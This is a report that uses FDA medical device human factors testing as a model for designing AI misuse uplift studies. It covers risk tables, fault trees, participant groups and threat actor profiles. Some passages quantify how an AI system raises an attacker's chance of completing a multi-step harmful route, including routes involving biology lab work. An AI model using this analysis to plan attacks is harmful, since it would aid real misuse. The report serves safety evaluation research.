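# Medical device human factors validation testing as a model for testing misuse tasks in AI uplift studies

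## What device human factors tests and AI uplift studies each measure

Human factors validation testing is the final check on how people use a new medical device. People who resemble the device's real users perform its safety-critical tasks under realistic conditions while observers record their mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this testing when a mistake in use could cause serious harm. An AI uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have access to an AI system with people who don't, to measure how much access changes what they can do. Some uplift studies concern ordinary work such as programming or customer service, while others concern misuse and test whether an AI system would help someone carry out a harmful project, for instance in biology or computer security.

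Both kinds of study involve a person, a product and a task. Device testing has a quarter century of written guidance, and device testers have already had to settle several problems that misuse researchers face, such as whom to recruit, which tasks to set and how closely to imitate real life. It is less clear that their answers apply to misuse studies, because device testers and misuse researchers hope for opposite results.

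### Why regulators test users as well as machines

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate, which a trained user normally programs on the pump. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 through 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. These figures cover every kind of fault, including software defects and broken casings, not just user mistakes. FDA also described screens that did not make clear whether to enter patient data in pounds or kilograms, which can lead to the wrong dose.

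A working pump can deliver a fatal dose. On July 31, 2006, a 43-year-old woman with advanced cancer left a Canadian clinic with a portable pump that should have given her 5,250 milligrams of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil over four days. She received all of it in four hours and died 22 days later. Dobish, Greenall and Hyland (2007) reported in *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* that the pump had run at 28.8 milliliters per hour instead of 1.2.

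ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) reconstructs a nurse's arithmetic in setting an infusion pump. The nurse, who was giving a four-day fluorouracil infusion for the first time, divided 5,250 milligrams by four days and then by the drug's concentration, 45.57 milligrams per milliliter, and correctly got 28.8 milliliters per day. But the pump took its rate in milliliters per hour, which required dividing again by 24. The pharmacy label listed both the daily and hourly figures, so the nurse found 28.8 when checking the label. A second nurse, unable to find a calculator, redid the calculation mentally and on paper and confirmed the setting. The pump then delivered the drug at 28.8 milliliters per hour.

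After the fatal overdose, investigators gave five participants the same model of pump and the same label information and watched them program it. Three entered wrong data. One of the three entered 28.8, read it aloud, and stood by it when an assistant playing the second nurse asked her to check. Two participants who had struggled with the programming did not criticize the design afterwards, which suggests that asking users for their opinion is a poor substitute for watching them. A test of five people, run after the event and with hints from the testers, cannot establish an error rate. But it reproduced the fatal mistake in a different person, and ISMP Canada found seven earlier cases of similar overdoses, all fatal, so carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain the error.

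Engineers who check a pump for leaks, battery life and software faults would not have caught this. In FDA's 2000 guidance, *Medical Device Use-Safety*, Kaye and Crowley wrote that hazards from the use of devices "might far exceed" those from device failure, in both frequency and consequence. They observed that designers had conventional methods for predicting how components fail but considered relatively few of the things a user might do. Since even a careful analyst cannot foresee every way of handling a device, they advised manufacturers to test prototypes with users.

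### The basic terms

The terms used here come from FDA's main guidance on human factors, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The 2016 guidance defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result that the user did not expect, that device failure alone did not cause, and that did or could cause harm. The fluorouracil overdose meets this definition. The nurse, expecting a four-day infusion, entered a daily rate where the pump required an hourly one. The pump ran as programmed, and the patient died.

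That definition does not depend on whether the nurse was to blame. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, a webinar on the guidance of the same name, FDA staff members Hoste, Feng and Wiyor quoted the agency's position that user error still counts as a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet requirements, because the manufacturer should have considered human factors during design.

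The user interface is every point where the user and device meet, including screens, buttons, alarms, packaging, labels, instructions and training. The misleading label in the Canadian case came from the clinic's pharmacy, not the pump's manufacturer, so a manufacturer that tested the pump with its own clear instructions could have missed the problem.

A user group is a set of people whose traits or tasks differ enough from other users' to change how they use the product. A nurse who programs a pump on a ward, a patient who manages one at home, and a technician who services the pump would normally belong to three different groups.

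A validation test, often called summative testing, is the final human factors test of a device's design. FDA calls for participants who represent the intended users and who perform every critical task, meaning every task where a mistake could cause serious harm. They use the final interface in conditions realistic enough for the results to hold in actual use. The results should show no remaining use errors that could cause serious harm and that changing the interface could prevent or reduce.

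FDA describes human factors validation testing as mainly qualitative. Testers record errors to find the part of the interface that caused them, not to estimate how often each error would occur. In a hypothetical example from FDA, three participants start purging an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the purge options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no mistake report the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests again, and the error does not recur.

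### FDA's guidance and the two standards

FDA has revised its advice several times since Kaye and Crowley's text of July 2000. In a draft of June 2011, FDA recommended testing where a manufacturer's analysis showed a moderate to high risk of use error. In the final version of February 2016, FDA emphasized severity instead, advising manufacturers to apply the human factors process if a use error could cause serious harm. FDA made this change because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and many use errors are discovered only by simulating use of the device and observing what happens.

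On the day it published the 2016 guidance, FDA also issued a draft list of device types, including infusion pumps, for which it wanted to see human factors data. It replaced the list with a new draft in December 2022, which it finalized on May 29, 2026 as *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026). Under the final guidance, manufacturers sort their submissions into three categories by risk and send in validation results only for the third. At an online town hall in July, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff explained that the 2016 guidance covers how to do human factors work while developing a device and the new one covers what to report.

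FDA then revised the older document too, releasing *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) on August 3, 2026. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, identifies three changes: FDA updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation so that it points to the May guidance, and deleted the appendix that held an eight-part outline for reports. The new definitions include "normal use" and "use-related risk analysis", which is a table that lists every user task with its possible use errors, their harms, the risk controls and how the manufacturer tests each control. A "task" is now defined as one or more user interactions with a device to achieve a desired result, whereas the 2016 text referred to actions performed to achieve a goal.

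Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's core expectations as unchanged, including validation tests with representative users from each distinct population. Emergo by UL advises manufacturers, so it had little reason to play down the changes.

None of this guidance is binding. FDA uses "should" to mean a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. A separate rule, the Quality Management System Regulation, legally requires makers of certain finished devices to validate their designs, as FDA staff pointed out at the town hall.

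Two international standards supply much of the terminology and framework for the tests. The broader one is ISO 14971, whose current edition the International Organization for Standardization published in 2019 and confirmed in 2025 (ISO, 2019). It gives manufacturers a process for identifying all kinds of hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, controlling them, and monitoring whether the controls work. FDA takes its ranking of remedies from this standard, with safer design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and warnings or training last. The Canadian cancer board responded to the overdose in a similar way. Dobish and colleagues reported that it removed the daily rate from its labels and also decided to switch fluorouracil to pumps driven by a stretched balloon, so that nobody has to key in a rate.

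IEC 62366-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives manufacturers a process for analyzing, specifying, developing and evaluating a device's usability as it relates to safety. The standard covers only normal use, which includes both correct use and use errors (IEC, 2020). Manufacturers can use the process to identify abnormal use, meaning deliberate violations that the interface cannot reasonably prevent, but not to assess or reduce the risks from it. FDA's definition of use error also excludes deliberate misuse, because someone who sets a lethal infusion rate on purpose gets the result they expected. Device testing therefore largely leaves out the conduct that misuse studies examine.

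### What an uplift study measures

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines human uplift studies as studies that measure how AI access affects human performance, through randomized controlled trials or similar methods. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system and compare the groups' performance. Paskov and colleagues concede that the word "uplift" is too strong, since some of these studies find no improvement. They interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies, all but one of them randomized. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies examined, in some capacity, whether AI could enable worst-case misuse by an attacker.

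Participants in a misuse study work on misuse tasks, which are either steps someone would have to complete to reach a harmful end or harmless exercises that require the same skills.

Governments and developers have turned to uplift studies partly because laws and company policies now rely on evaluations. Paskov and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models; laws in New York and California that require companies to report safety evaluations publicly; and developers' commitments to act when a model crosses a risk threshold. Most evaluations, however, compare AI systems with one another. A multiple-choice benchmark measures which questions a model can answer, but not whether a person gets further by using it. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, does involve people, but it often lacks the controlled comparison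 needed to establish cause.

Uplift studies need human participants for the same reason that pump tests need nurses. A model may be able to produce the right answer, but its user may fail to ask for it, misread it or be unable to act on it. Only a study with users can show how often that happens.

Device human factors testing and AI uplift studies developed separately. Paskov and colleagues trace the uplift method to medicine, economics, social science and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), and do not mention device validation testing in that account. The method uplift studies took from medicine was the clinical trial, which belongs to a different tradition from FDA's small, diagnostic tests of interfaces. Neither FDA nor Paskov and colleagues compare uplift studies with device tests, so this report draws the analogy from their separate documents.

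### The reversal of pass and fail

A device tester hopes that every participant will succeed. A misuse tester whose participants succeed has found a possible danger.

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and each participant has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. About 35 percent of participants will complete all ten correctly (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), and about 65 percent will make at least one mistake. If the job is programming a pump and any mistake could kill, the design is unacceptable because 65 percent of participants make one. If the job is instead a harmful project and this route to the harm requires all ten tasks, the results are alarming because 35 percent of participants succeed. Swapping "pass" and "fail" in a device test is therefore not enough, since the same results can be unacceptable in both kinds of test.

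The misuse tester also needs to know what share of people would finish the project without an AI system. If 35 percent finish with the AI system and 35 percent finish without one, the danger is real but the AI system has not added to it. Device testers don't need this comparison, because FDA's criterion is only whether serious and preventable use errors remain in the design.

The reversal also changes how unusually able participants can distort a test's results. FDA warns that participants in early device tests may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful, which may lead a manufacturer to underestimate a device's problems. In a misuse test, unusually able participants may succeed with or without the AI system, hiding the help it would give to less able people.

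Bored or hurried participants in a device test make a pump look worse than it is, and the manufacturer pays for a needless redesign. In a misuse study, such participants give up on tasks that a determined person would finish, which makes the AI system look safer than it is. A manufacturer therefore has more commercial reason to avoid half-hearted testing than a developer who hopes to release a model, since the developer is likely to get the result it wants from such a test.

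## Listing the tasks and finding the critical ones

Device testers cannot have participants perform every task a product involves, so the manufacturer first uses a table, the use-related risk analysis (URRA), to identify which tasks matter for safety. FDA's draft *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024) explains how to build the table in seven steps for drugs and combination products, which join a drug to a device, such as prefilled injectors. The table for ordinary devices is much the same. On slides for its July 2026 town hall, FDA showed a version that splits the entry for harm into three columns: the hazardous situation, the harm that could follow, and its severity.

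### Building the table

The analyst begins by listing every task, whether or not it looks dangerous. In its 2016 guidance, FDA did this for a hand-held blood glucose meter, which people with diabetes use to decide on treatment, such as how much insulin to take. The user:

1. puts a test strip into the meter
2. pricks a finger
3. applies blood to the tip of the strip
4. waits for the result
5. reads the value on the display
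6. interprets the value
7. decides what to do next

The last three tasks take place almost entirely in the user's head, and an analyst who watched only people's hands would leave them out.

Next, the analyst looks for the use errors that someone could reasonably be expected to make on each task. The simplest is not doing the task. FDA suggests finding others by considering whether the user might fail to notice something, misinterpret it, or be physically unable to act on it. Manufacturers can also consult complaint files, the staff who train customers, and public databases of adverse events. In *Medical Device Use Error*, Strochlic and Wiklund count dozens of possible errors in inserting the test strip alone. A user might put it in backwards or upside down, push it into the socket meant for a cable, or smear it with hand gel.

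For each error, the analyst then works out the harm it would cause if it happened once and if the user kept repeating it. Missing one injection may change little, for example, but missing them for months leaves a disease untreated.

The fourth step is to mark each task as critical or not. A task is critical if skipping it, or any one way of doing it wrongly, would be dangerous. Inserting a strip backwards may delay the user by a few seconds, but inserting a used strip may produce a false reading, so inserting the strip is a critical task.

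The analyst then records the risk control for each error and how the manufacturer will check that the control works. Some checks don't require users. In FDA's sample table for an injector, for example, engineering tests confirm that a pull of one to two newtons removes the cap.

The seventh step, updating the table, continues for as long as the product is on the market, partly because a control can add new tasks for the user. In an FDA example, the maker of a wearable pump discovers that some users don't notice a blocked line, and adds an alarm. The alarm protects only users who hear it and respond, so responding to it becomes another task with its own possible errors.

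FDA's glucose meter example only lists the tasks. The rows below are illustrative, with details from FDA's 2020 guidance on home glucose meters and a 2026 recall.

| Task | Possible use error | What could follow | Critical? | Risk control | Check on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insert strip | User inserts a used strip | False reading, then the wrong insulin dose | Yes | Meter recognizes used strips and gives no result | Laboratory test with used strips |
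| 3. Apply blood | User applies too little | Inaccurate reading, then the wrong insulin dose | Yes | Meter detects the small sample and gives no result | Laboratory test with smaller and smaller samples; users respond to the error message in simulated use |
| 6. Interpret result | User takes a warning of very high glucose for a faulty strip | Delayed treatment, possibly loss of consciousness or death | Yes | Different messages for high glucose and strip faults | Simulated use, then questions about what each message means |

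In the first two rows, the meter detects the mistake. FDA advises against relying on users to see whether they have applied enough blood.

The third row comes from a real product. According to FDA's *Risks of Using TRUE METRIX Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems by Trividia Health* (2026), these meters displayed the code E-5 both for a faulty strip and for blood glucose above 600 milligrams per deciliter, which is an emergency. FDA's 2020 guidance had recommended a message such as "high" or "low" for extreme results. A user who assumed the strip was faulty might delay treatment, while one who assumed their glucose was high might treat a condition they didn't have. By January 16, 2026, the manufacturer had reported 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the problem. Reading and interpreting need separate rows because a user could read "E-5" correctly and still make the error.

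### Working up from the step and down from the harm

Two older engineering methods help analysts fill in the table. The first, failure mode and effects analysis, starts with a single step and works upward to the harm. FDA recommends doing it as a team, which might include a patient who uses the device, a clinician, a design engineer and a human factors specialist. For each task, the team imagines how it could go wrong and traces the consequences.

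In fault tree analysis, the team works in the other direction, from a harm or hazard at the top of a diagram down through its possible causes, and then their causes. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together.

Suppose the harm at the top is that someone with normal glucose takes insulin for high glucose. One branch ends in an "and" gate with two causes beneath it: the meter shows E-5 because of a faulty strip, and the user takes E-5 to mean high glucose. A team working upward from the strip could easily miss this combination, because it might note that a faulty strip triggers an error code and assume that the user will try another strip. The harm occurs only if both events happen, and working down from the harm makes the team look for such combinations.

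Both methods find only what the team can think of, so manufacturers still have to watch people use the device. Manufacturers discover some errors only in the final validation test.

### Why severity decides

Engineers traditionally scored a possible failure by multiplying its likelihood rating by its severity rating. On ten-point scales, a nuisance rated 8 for likelihood and 2 for severity scores 16. A lethal error rated 1 for likelihood and 10 for severity scores 10, so the nuisance gets attention first.

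FDA's objection is that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a use error well. Strochlic and Wiklund note that an engineer can operate switches continuously for weeks to find their failure rate, but can't ask 10,000 people to program an infusion pump in order to count a rare mistake. They argue that analysts' guesses at likelihood could differ by several orders of magnitude. They therefore use severity alone to decide whether an error needs a control, and concede that the result is no longer, strictly speaking, a measure of risk.

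Severity is hard to judge too. A needlestick may cause a moment's pain or a fatal infection. The webinar description for Emergo by UL's *Perspectives on Use Error Harm Estimation* (2025) warns that one team might rate a needlestick from an insulin pen as catastrophic while another rates it as minor or negligible. The presenters, one of whom was Wiklund, set the probability of the use error at 100 percent and consider only the probability of later events, including whether anyone would detect the error and whether treatment would work. They also caution that rating everything as catastrophic could keep useful devices from patients.

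### "Harm" and "serious harm"

For an ordinary device, the serious harm that makes a task critical is death or serious injury. In a 2022 draft, FDA defined a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent it. For combination products, FDA drops the word "serious", so any harm makes a task critical.

FDA's *Application of Human Factors Engineering Principles for Combination Products* (2023) explains that using a drug and a device together can create risks that neither has alone. FDA also counts compromised medical care as harm, which for these products includes medication errors. In one of its examples, a patient has to load a drug capsule into an inhaler. A patient who swallows the capsule instead may feel no ill effects, but the lungs go untreated, so loading the capsule is a critical task. FDA would probably not count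 removing the cap of an injector for non-urgent treatment as critical, because a user who struggles with it loses only a little time.

Emergo by UL (2021) reported that, under the broader definition, most tasks in validation tests of combination products end up as critical, even for drugs such as growth hormone, where a missed dose might do no physical harm. Testing them all is usually feasible, because a participant can complete every step with most combination products in a session of one to two hours. Many complex devices have too many steps to test in that time. This is a practical argument for keeping "serious" in the device definition, since testers with limited time need a shorter list, though FDA does not give it as its reason.

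The definition also affects how much evidence a manufacturer has to send to FDA. Lenz (2026) observed in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that it had not always been clear which devices needed test data in their submissions. Under FDA's 2022 draft, any new device with a critical task needed it. BioWorld reported that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association and others objected that the draft's use of critical tasks would greatly expand the need for studies. The final guidance of May 2026 is more lenient. At the town hall, FDA staff gave the example of a new single-use blood lancet. It has critical tasks, but it is simple, resembles lancets long on the market and has adequate risk controls, so its maker can submit a written rationale instead of test results.

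### The table for a misuse study

The misuse version of the table that follows is an original adaptation of FDA's.

Harm in a misuse study usually requires a series of successes, so the counterpart of a critical task is a necessary task, which a person must complete to reach the harmful outcome by a given route. On a fault tree, critical tasks tend to be beneath "or" gates and necessary tasks beneath "and" gates.

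This makes failure mode analysis less useful. An analyst who follows a single successful step upward will usually find that nothing harmful happens, because the other steps have not been done. It makes more sense to start from the harmful outcome and work down.

Severity no longer helps to rank the tasks either, because every task on a route leads to the same outcome. The analyst has to rank them by difficulty, which means estimating a probability, as FDA gave up on doing. That is less of a problem here, because a device maker worries about mistakes that might occur once in 10,000 uses, while a misuse researcher often needs to know whether 30 percent or 60 percent of people can complete a step, which an experiment of reasonable size can measure. Steps that almost nobody completes remain hard to measure.

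Each row in the misuse table would list a necessary task, the routes that depend on it, the ways people fail at it, and the share who succeed without AI. It would also describe how the AI system helps, which might be by supplying missing knowledge, diagnosing a failed attempt, or doing the step itself if the work is done on a computer. Finally, it would include any other way to get the same result and how researchers could test the task safely.

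AI can add little to a task that nearly everyone can do unaided. If nobody can do a task even with the AI system, the route that depends on it can't be completed, at least by people like those in the study. Researchers learn most from tasks between these extremes. They also have to guard the finished table, since it would show an attacker which steps are hard and where an AI system helps.

Most harmful outcomes can be reached by more than one route. A fault tree represents this with an "or" gate at the top and an "and" gate for each route. Suppose one route requires tasks A, B and C, and another requires A, D and E. Safety engineers call each set of tasks a minimal cut set, meaning a group of events that is just enough to bring about the outcome. Task A appears in both sets, so anyone who fails at it can't complete either route. Only the first route requires task B, so a person who can't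 do it may switch to the second.

An AI system can therefore increase the danger without helping on the route that researchers chose to test. Suppose people have an 8 percent chance of success on the first route and a 2 percent chance on the second, and that AI leaves the first unchanged but raises the second to 20 percent. A study of the first route would find no uplift, although the chance of success for a person who picks the better route has risen from 8 percent to 20 percent. The tree also omits routes that the analysts never thought of, and an AI system might suggest one. Researchers can guard against this by letting some participants choose their own approach to a harmless version of the problem.

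### A route with five steps

Consider a route with five necessary steps. Without AI, people succeed at them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. If the steps are independent, as in the earlier ten-task example, the chance of completing the route is the product of the five:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.08, or about 8 percent.

An AI system that raises the probability of the third step from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the total, to about 16 percent. Raising the first step from 0.8 to 1.0 brings the total to only about 10 percent, because the total grows by the same factor as the step's probability, which here increases by only a quarter.

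The comparison is slightly unfair because the third step gained 0.3 and the first only 0.2, but a gain of 0.2 on the third step would still bring the total to about 13 percent. The next table shows the effect of AI making one step certain and leaving the rest unchanged.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Chance of completing the route if AI makes this step certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10% |
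| 2 | 0.7 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 10% |

The hardest step also limits how much people gain from help with the other steps. If AI guaranteed success on every other step but did not help with the third, only 30 percent of people would finish.

Testing only the third step could miss a larger effect spread across all five. If AI raises the success rate at every step by just 0.1, the chance of completing all five becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 18 percent, which is more than the system achieved by doubling the success rate at the hardest step. None of the five improvements looks alarming on its own, and a small study could easily miss all of them.

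### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying the five probabilities is valid only if the steps are independent, and they rarely will be, because a person who is good at one technical step is likely to be good at the next.

Suppose half the population is skilled and always succeeds at every step except the third, where their chance of success is 0.6. The other half has chances of 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 at the five steps. The averages are the same as before: 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. But 60 percent of the skilled half completes the route and nobody in the other half does, so the total is 30 percent, nearly four times the earlier figure. If instead everyone had at least one step they couldn't do, the averages could still be the same and the total would be zero. Researchers who test each step on a different set of people cannot tell these cases apart.

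The total then depends on whom the AI system helps. Suppose it again raises the average at the third step from 0.3 to 0.6. If it makes the skilled half certain to succeed at that step and brings the unskilled half up to 0.2, the total rises from 30 percent to about 50. If it gives the unskilled half a chance of 0.6 and does nothing for the skilled half, the total rises only to about 31 percent, because the unskilled still fail at other steps. A study that reported only the average for the third step would show the same uplift in both cases.

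Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next, since someone who does the second step badly may start the third with poor material. If researchers give every participant a good starting point for each step, they remove this difficulty and may overestimate how many people would complete the whole route. At the town hall, FDA staff said that a validation test should put its tasks in a logical order that represents the natural workflow. Misuse researchers could partly address the problem in the same way, by having some participants work through several harmless steps in sequence, using their own earlier results.

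Real people can also try again. With three independent attempts at the third step, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. This raises the chance of completing the route without AI from 8 percent to about 18 percent, assuming the person can tell when an attempt has failed and is able to try again. A study that allows only one attempt would not measure the effect of persistence or any help AI gives in recognizing a failure.

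Finally, a person may be able to skip a step, buy its result or hire someone to do it. The third step on the fault tree then becomes an "or" gate, which the person can pass by either doing the work or buying the result. Suppose the purchase has a 50 percent chance of success, independent of the person's own skill, and the person tries both. Without AI, the chance of getting past the third step is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5), or 0.65. With an AI system that raises the person's own chance to 0.6, it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8. The chance of completing the route rises from about 17 percent to about 22 percent, an increase of less than a quarter, whereas the same help doubled it when nobody could buy the result.

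The third step may hardly be an obstacle for someone with money and contacts, but it may determine whether someone working alone succeeds. The success rates in a misuse table therefore apply only to a particular threat actor profile, a description of the skills, resources and aims of the people the study is meant to represent.

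## Choosing participants who represent the real users

A nurse who has programmed pumps for ten years may pass a test that a patient at home would fail. FDA considers resemblance to real users the most important factor in choosing participants. Real attackers don't volunteer for studies, so misuse researchers have the added difficulty of deciding which law-abiding people resemble attackers.

### When users belong in separate groups

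FDA's rule is to group users separately when their traits or tasks would change how they use a device. Children and adults are therefore in different groups when both will use it, as are health professionals and lay users.

Each user group needs its own participants, generally at least 15, because a mixed sample can hide one group's errors. Suppose 13 nurses and two patients test a pump, and both patients misread the screen. The manufacturer might attribute two errors among 15 people to chance, even though every patient in the test made one.

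FDA advises manufacturers to concentrate on traits that could affect how people use the device, such as age, literacy, impairments and occupational specialty. Diabetes can damage eyesight and nerves, for example, so a test of a glucose meter should include people with those problems. A manufacturer that chooses not to design for these users should explain in the labeling what abilities a user needs.

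For misuse, the rule puts people in separate groups if they would need different help from an AI system or face different tasks. Someone who has worked in a laboratory can already do steps that would stop a beginner, so they belong in different groups. Two beginners with different political grievances can share a group if they would use the system in the same way. An AI developer also can't exclude a group of attackers by labeling the product as unsuitable for them.

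Mixing groups can hide the effect of AI as well. Suppose an AI system raises experts' chance of completing a project from 20 percent to 50 percent and leaves beginners at zero. If each arm of a trial has 90 beginners and 10 experts, about two people will succeed in the arm without AI and five in the arm with it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and researchers who looked only at the totals would miss a large effect on experts.

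Even "novice" can cover people with different backgrounds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere.

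*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studied work done on computers, relied on participants to report their own backgrounds. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, while 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks. Because the two groups did different tasks, the results can't show which group AI helped more.

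### Employees, residents and training

FDA tells manufacturers not to use their own employees as participants, to minimize bias. An employee may already know the product's menus, or may want it to pass. The exception is a device that only employees use, such as equipment for the manufacturer's specialized service staff.

An AI developer's employees could bias a misuse study in either direction. They probably know how to get good answers from the system, which would exaggerate the help that most attackers would receive. They may also give up on a hard task sooner than an outsider would, because they want the company to release the model. Researchers can't easily correct for this, because they don't know which effect is larger. As in device testing, though, there is an exception. Employees are the right participants if the threat is an insider who misuses an unreleased model.

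For devices sold in the United States, FDA expects participants to live there, because clinical practices, units of measurement and language vary between countries. An American glucose meter shows milligrams per deciliter, for example, while a British one shows millimoles per liter. FDA considers exceptions case by case.

A misuse study has no such national market, since people in many countries can use the same AI system. But the reason for the rule still applies. Someone who writes to the system in another language or struggles to buy laboratory supplies might get a different amount of help from it. Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston and required participants to know enough English to follow written protocols, so their results may not hold for people elsewhere.

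Participants' training must also match that of real users, or FDA considers the validation test invalid. If most users would get little or no training, participants should get none. Because people forget, the manufacturer should also leave a gap between the training and the test. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but in other cases a day or more is appropriate. With a home device, participants might take the instructions away to review, as real patients could. These rules date from 2016, and Research Collective lists no change to them in the August 2026 revision.

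Device testers worry that participants were trained too recently, but misuse researchers have more reason to worry that participants have practiced too little, because an attacker can rehearse indefinitely. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour introduction to AI systems before assigning them to groups, and forbade them to study the laboratory techniques outside the sessions. The ban kept outside study from skewing the comparison between groups, but a real attacker would presumably study outside the lab, so both groups may have made less progress than attackers would.

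The delay between training and testing, which gives participants time to forget, matters less when they can ask the AI system to remind them. It still matters for manual skills, which a person may lose in the weeks between learning them and needing them.

### The threat actor profile as a user description

FDA advises manufacturers to write down, before testing, who the users are, which of their characteristics could affect safe use, and how much training they will have. The threat actor profile serves the same purpose in a misuse study.

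The attacker profiles that AI developers publish are often too vague to use for recruiting participants. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares how 12 developers' safety policies describe people who might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For these weapons, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and OpenAI to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A physics professor and a high school dropout would both fit Amazon's phrase, though they would probably use an AI system very differently. Magic, a smaller developer, describes its cyberattacker more specifically, as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

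Zhang objects that two developers may appear to measure the same risk while imagining different attackers. As a remedy, Zhang proposes rating every attacker on six attributes, a method developed as a master's project at Tsinghua University. The last column of the table shows Zhang's ratings for an invented example, a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Example researcher |
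|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Uses existing interfaces | Extends what anyone thought possible | Runs own AI model |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Some specific expertise |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more | One person |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | Shared university laboratory |
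| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | One to six months |

To represent this researcher, Zhang suggests recruiting people with real expertise, such as postdoctoral fellows, instead of second-year undergraduates. The researcher already knows the subject, so the study should focus more on whether AI helps with planning than on whether it supplies facts. Zhang's other example is a group of five criminals who have more money and more skill with AI than the researcher but know little about their targets. A study of this group should test, over several sessions, whether AI fills gaps in their knowledge. A developer that called both the researcher and the group "moderately capable" might give them the same test.

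The ratings are less precise than they look. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond basic consumer products, which fits the lowest tier for technical sophistication, but assigns the researcher to the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. If the scale's inventor can misapply it, two developers could easily rate the same attacker differently. The evidence behind some tiers is also indirect. For time horizons, Zhang combined records of how long terrorists planned their attacks with data on how long intruders stayed in computer networks before detection, and acknowledges that neither was designed to capture misuse of AI.

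Five of the attributes have five tiers and one has four, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. No one could test them all, but FDA's rule for user groups can reduce the number. By that rule, two profiles need separate tests only if the difference between them would change how people use the AI system or which tasks they have to do.

Researchers also don't have to find participants who match a profile in every respect, because the study can supply the budget, equipment, teammates and time. They should recruit mainly for knowledge of the subject, which takes years to acquire, and skill in using AI, which a short course can teach only in part.

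Zhang wants developers to publish their profiles in advance and then explain how each test matched them, with an outside body checking. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already asks developers to describe any human comparison group and how they recruited it. With a published profile, readers would also know whom the participants represent. Zhang's six attributes leave out motive, but FDA's list of user traits includes willingness to learn a new device.

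### Who has taken part so far

Students are relatively easy to recruit for a long study. Hong and colleagues needed people who were free for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August, and 81 percent of participants were undergraduates. Undergraduates probably learn laboratory work faster than most beginners, which would raise success rates with and without AI.

How participants' skill affects measured uplift depends on how hard the task is. In the group without AI, 55 percent completed the cell-growing task, far more than the researchers had expected, which left less room for AI to help. Only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the full sequence of three core tasks, too few for the trial to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success. More capable participants might have revealed an effect, if there was one.

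Laboratory staff and domain experts need little help with basic steps, which lowers the measured uplift. But more of them will reach the hard steps, where researchers can see whether AI makes a difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists a 2024 trial in which OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students. Testing both lets researchers examine each group separately.

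Researchers who need to show participants sensitive material may prefer people with security clearances. This makes the study safer to run, but few people have clearances, and the vetting is meant to exclude people who resemble attackers. Some cleared staff may also work on closed networks where they get little practice with public AI systems, and that inexperience would lower the measured uplift.

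### Skill at using AI

FDA lists knowledge of similar devices and experience with the device itself among the traits that affect how well someone uses it. The counterpart in a misuse study is skill at using AI, which Zhang rates separately from knowledge of the subject. An expert biologist may have used only a basic chatbot, and a programmer who can build automated workflows around an AI model may know no biology.

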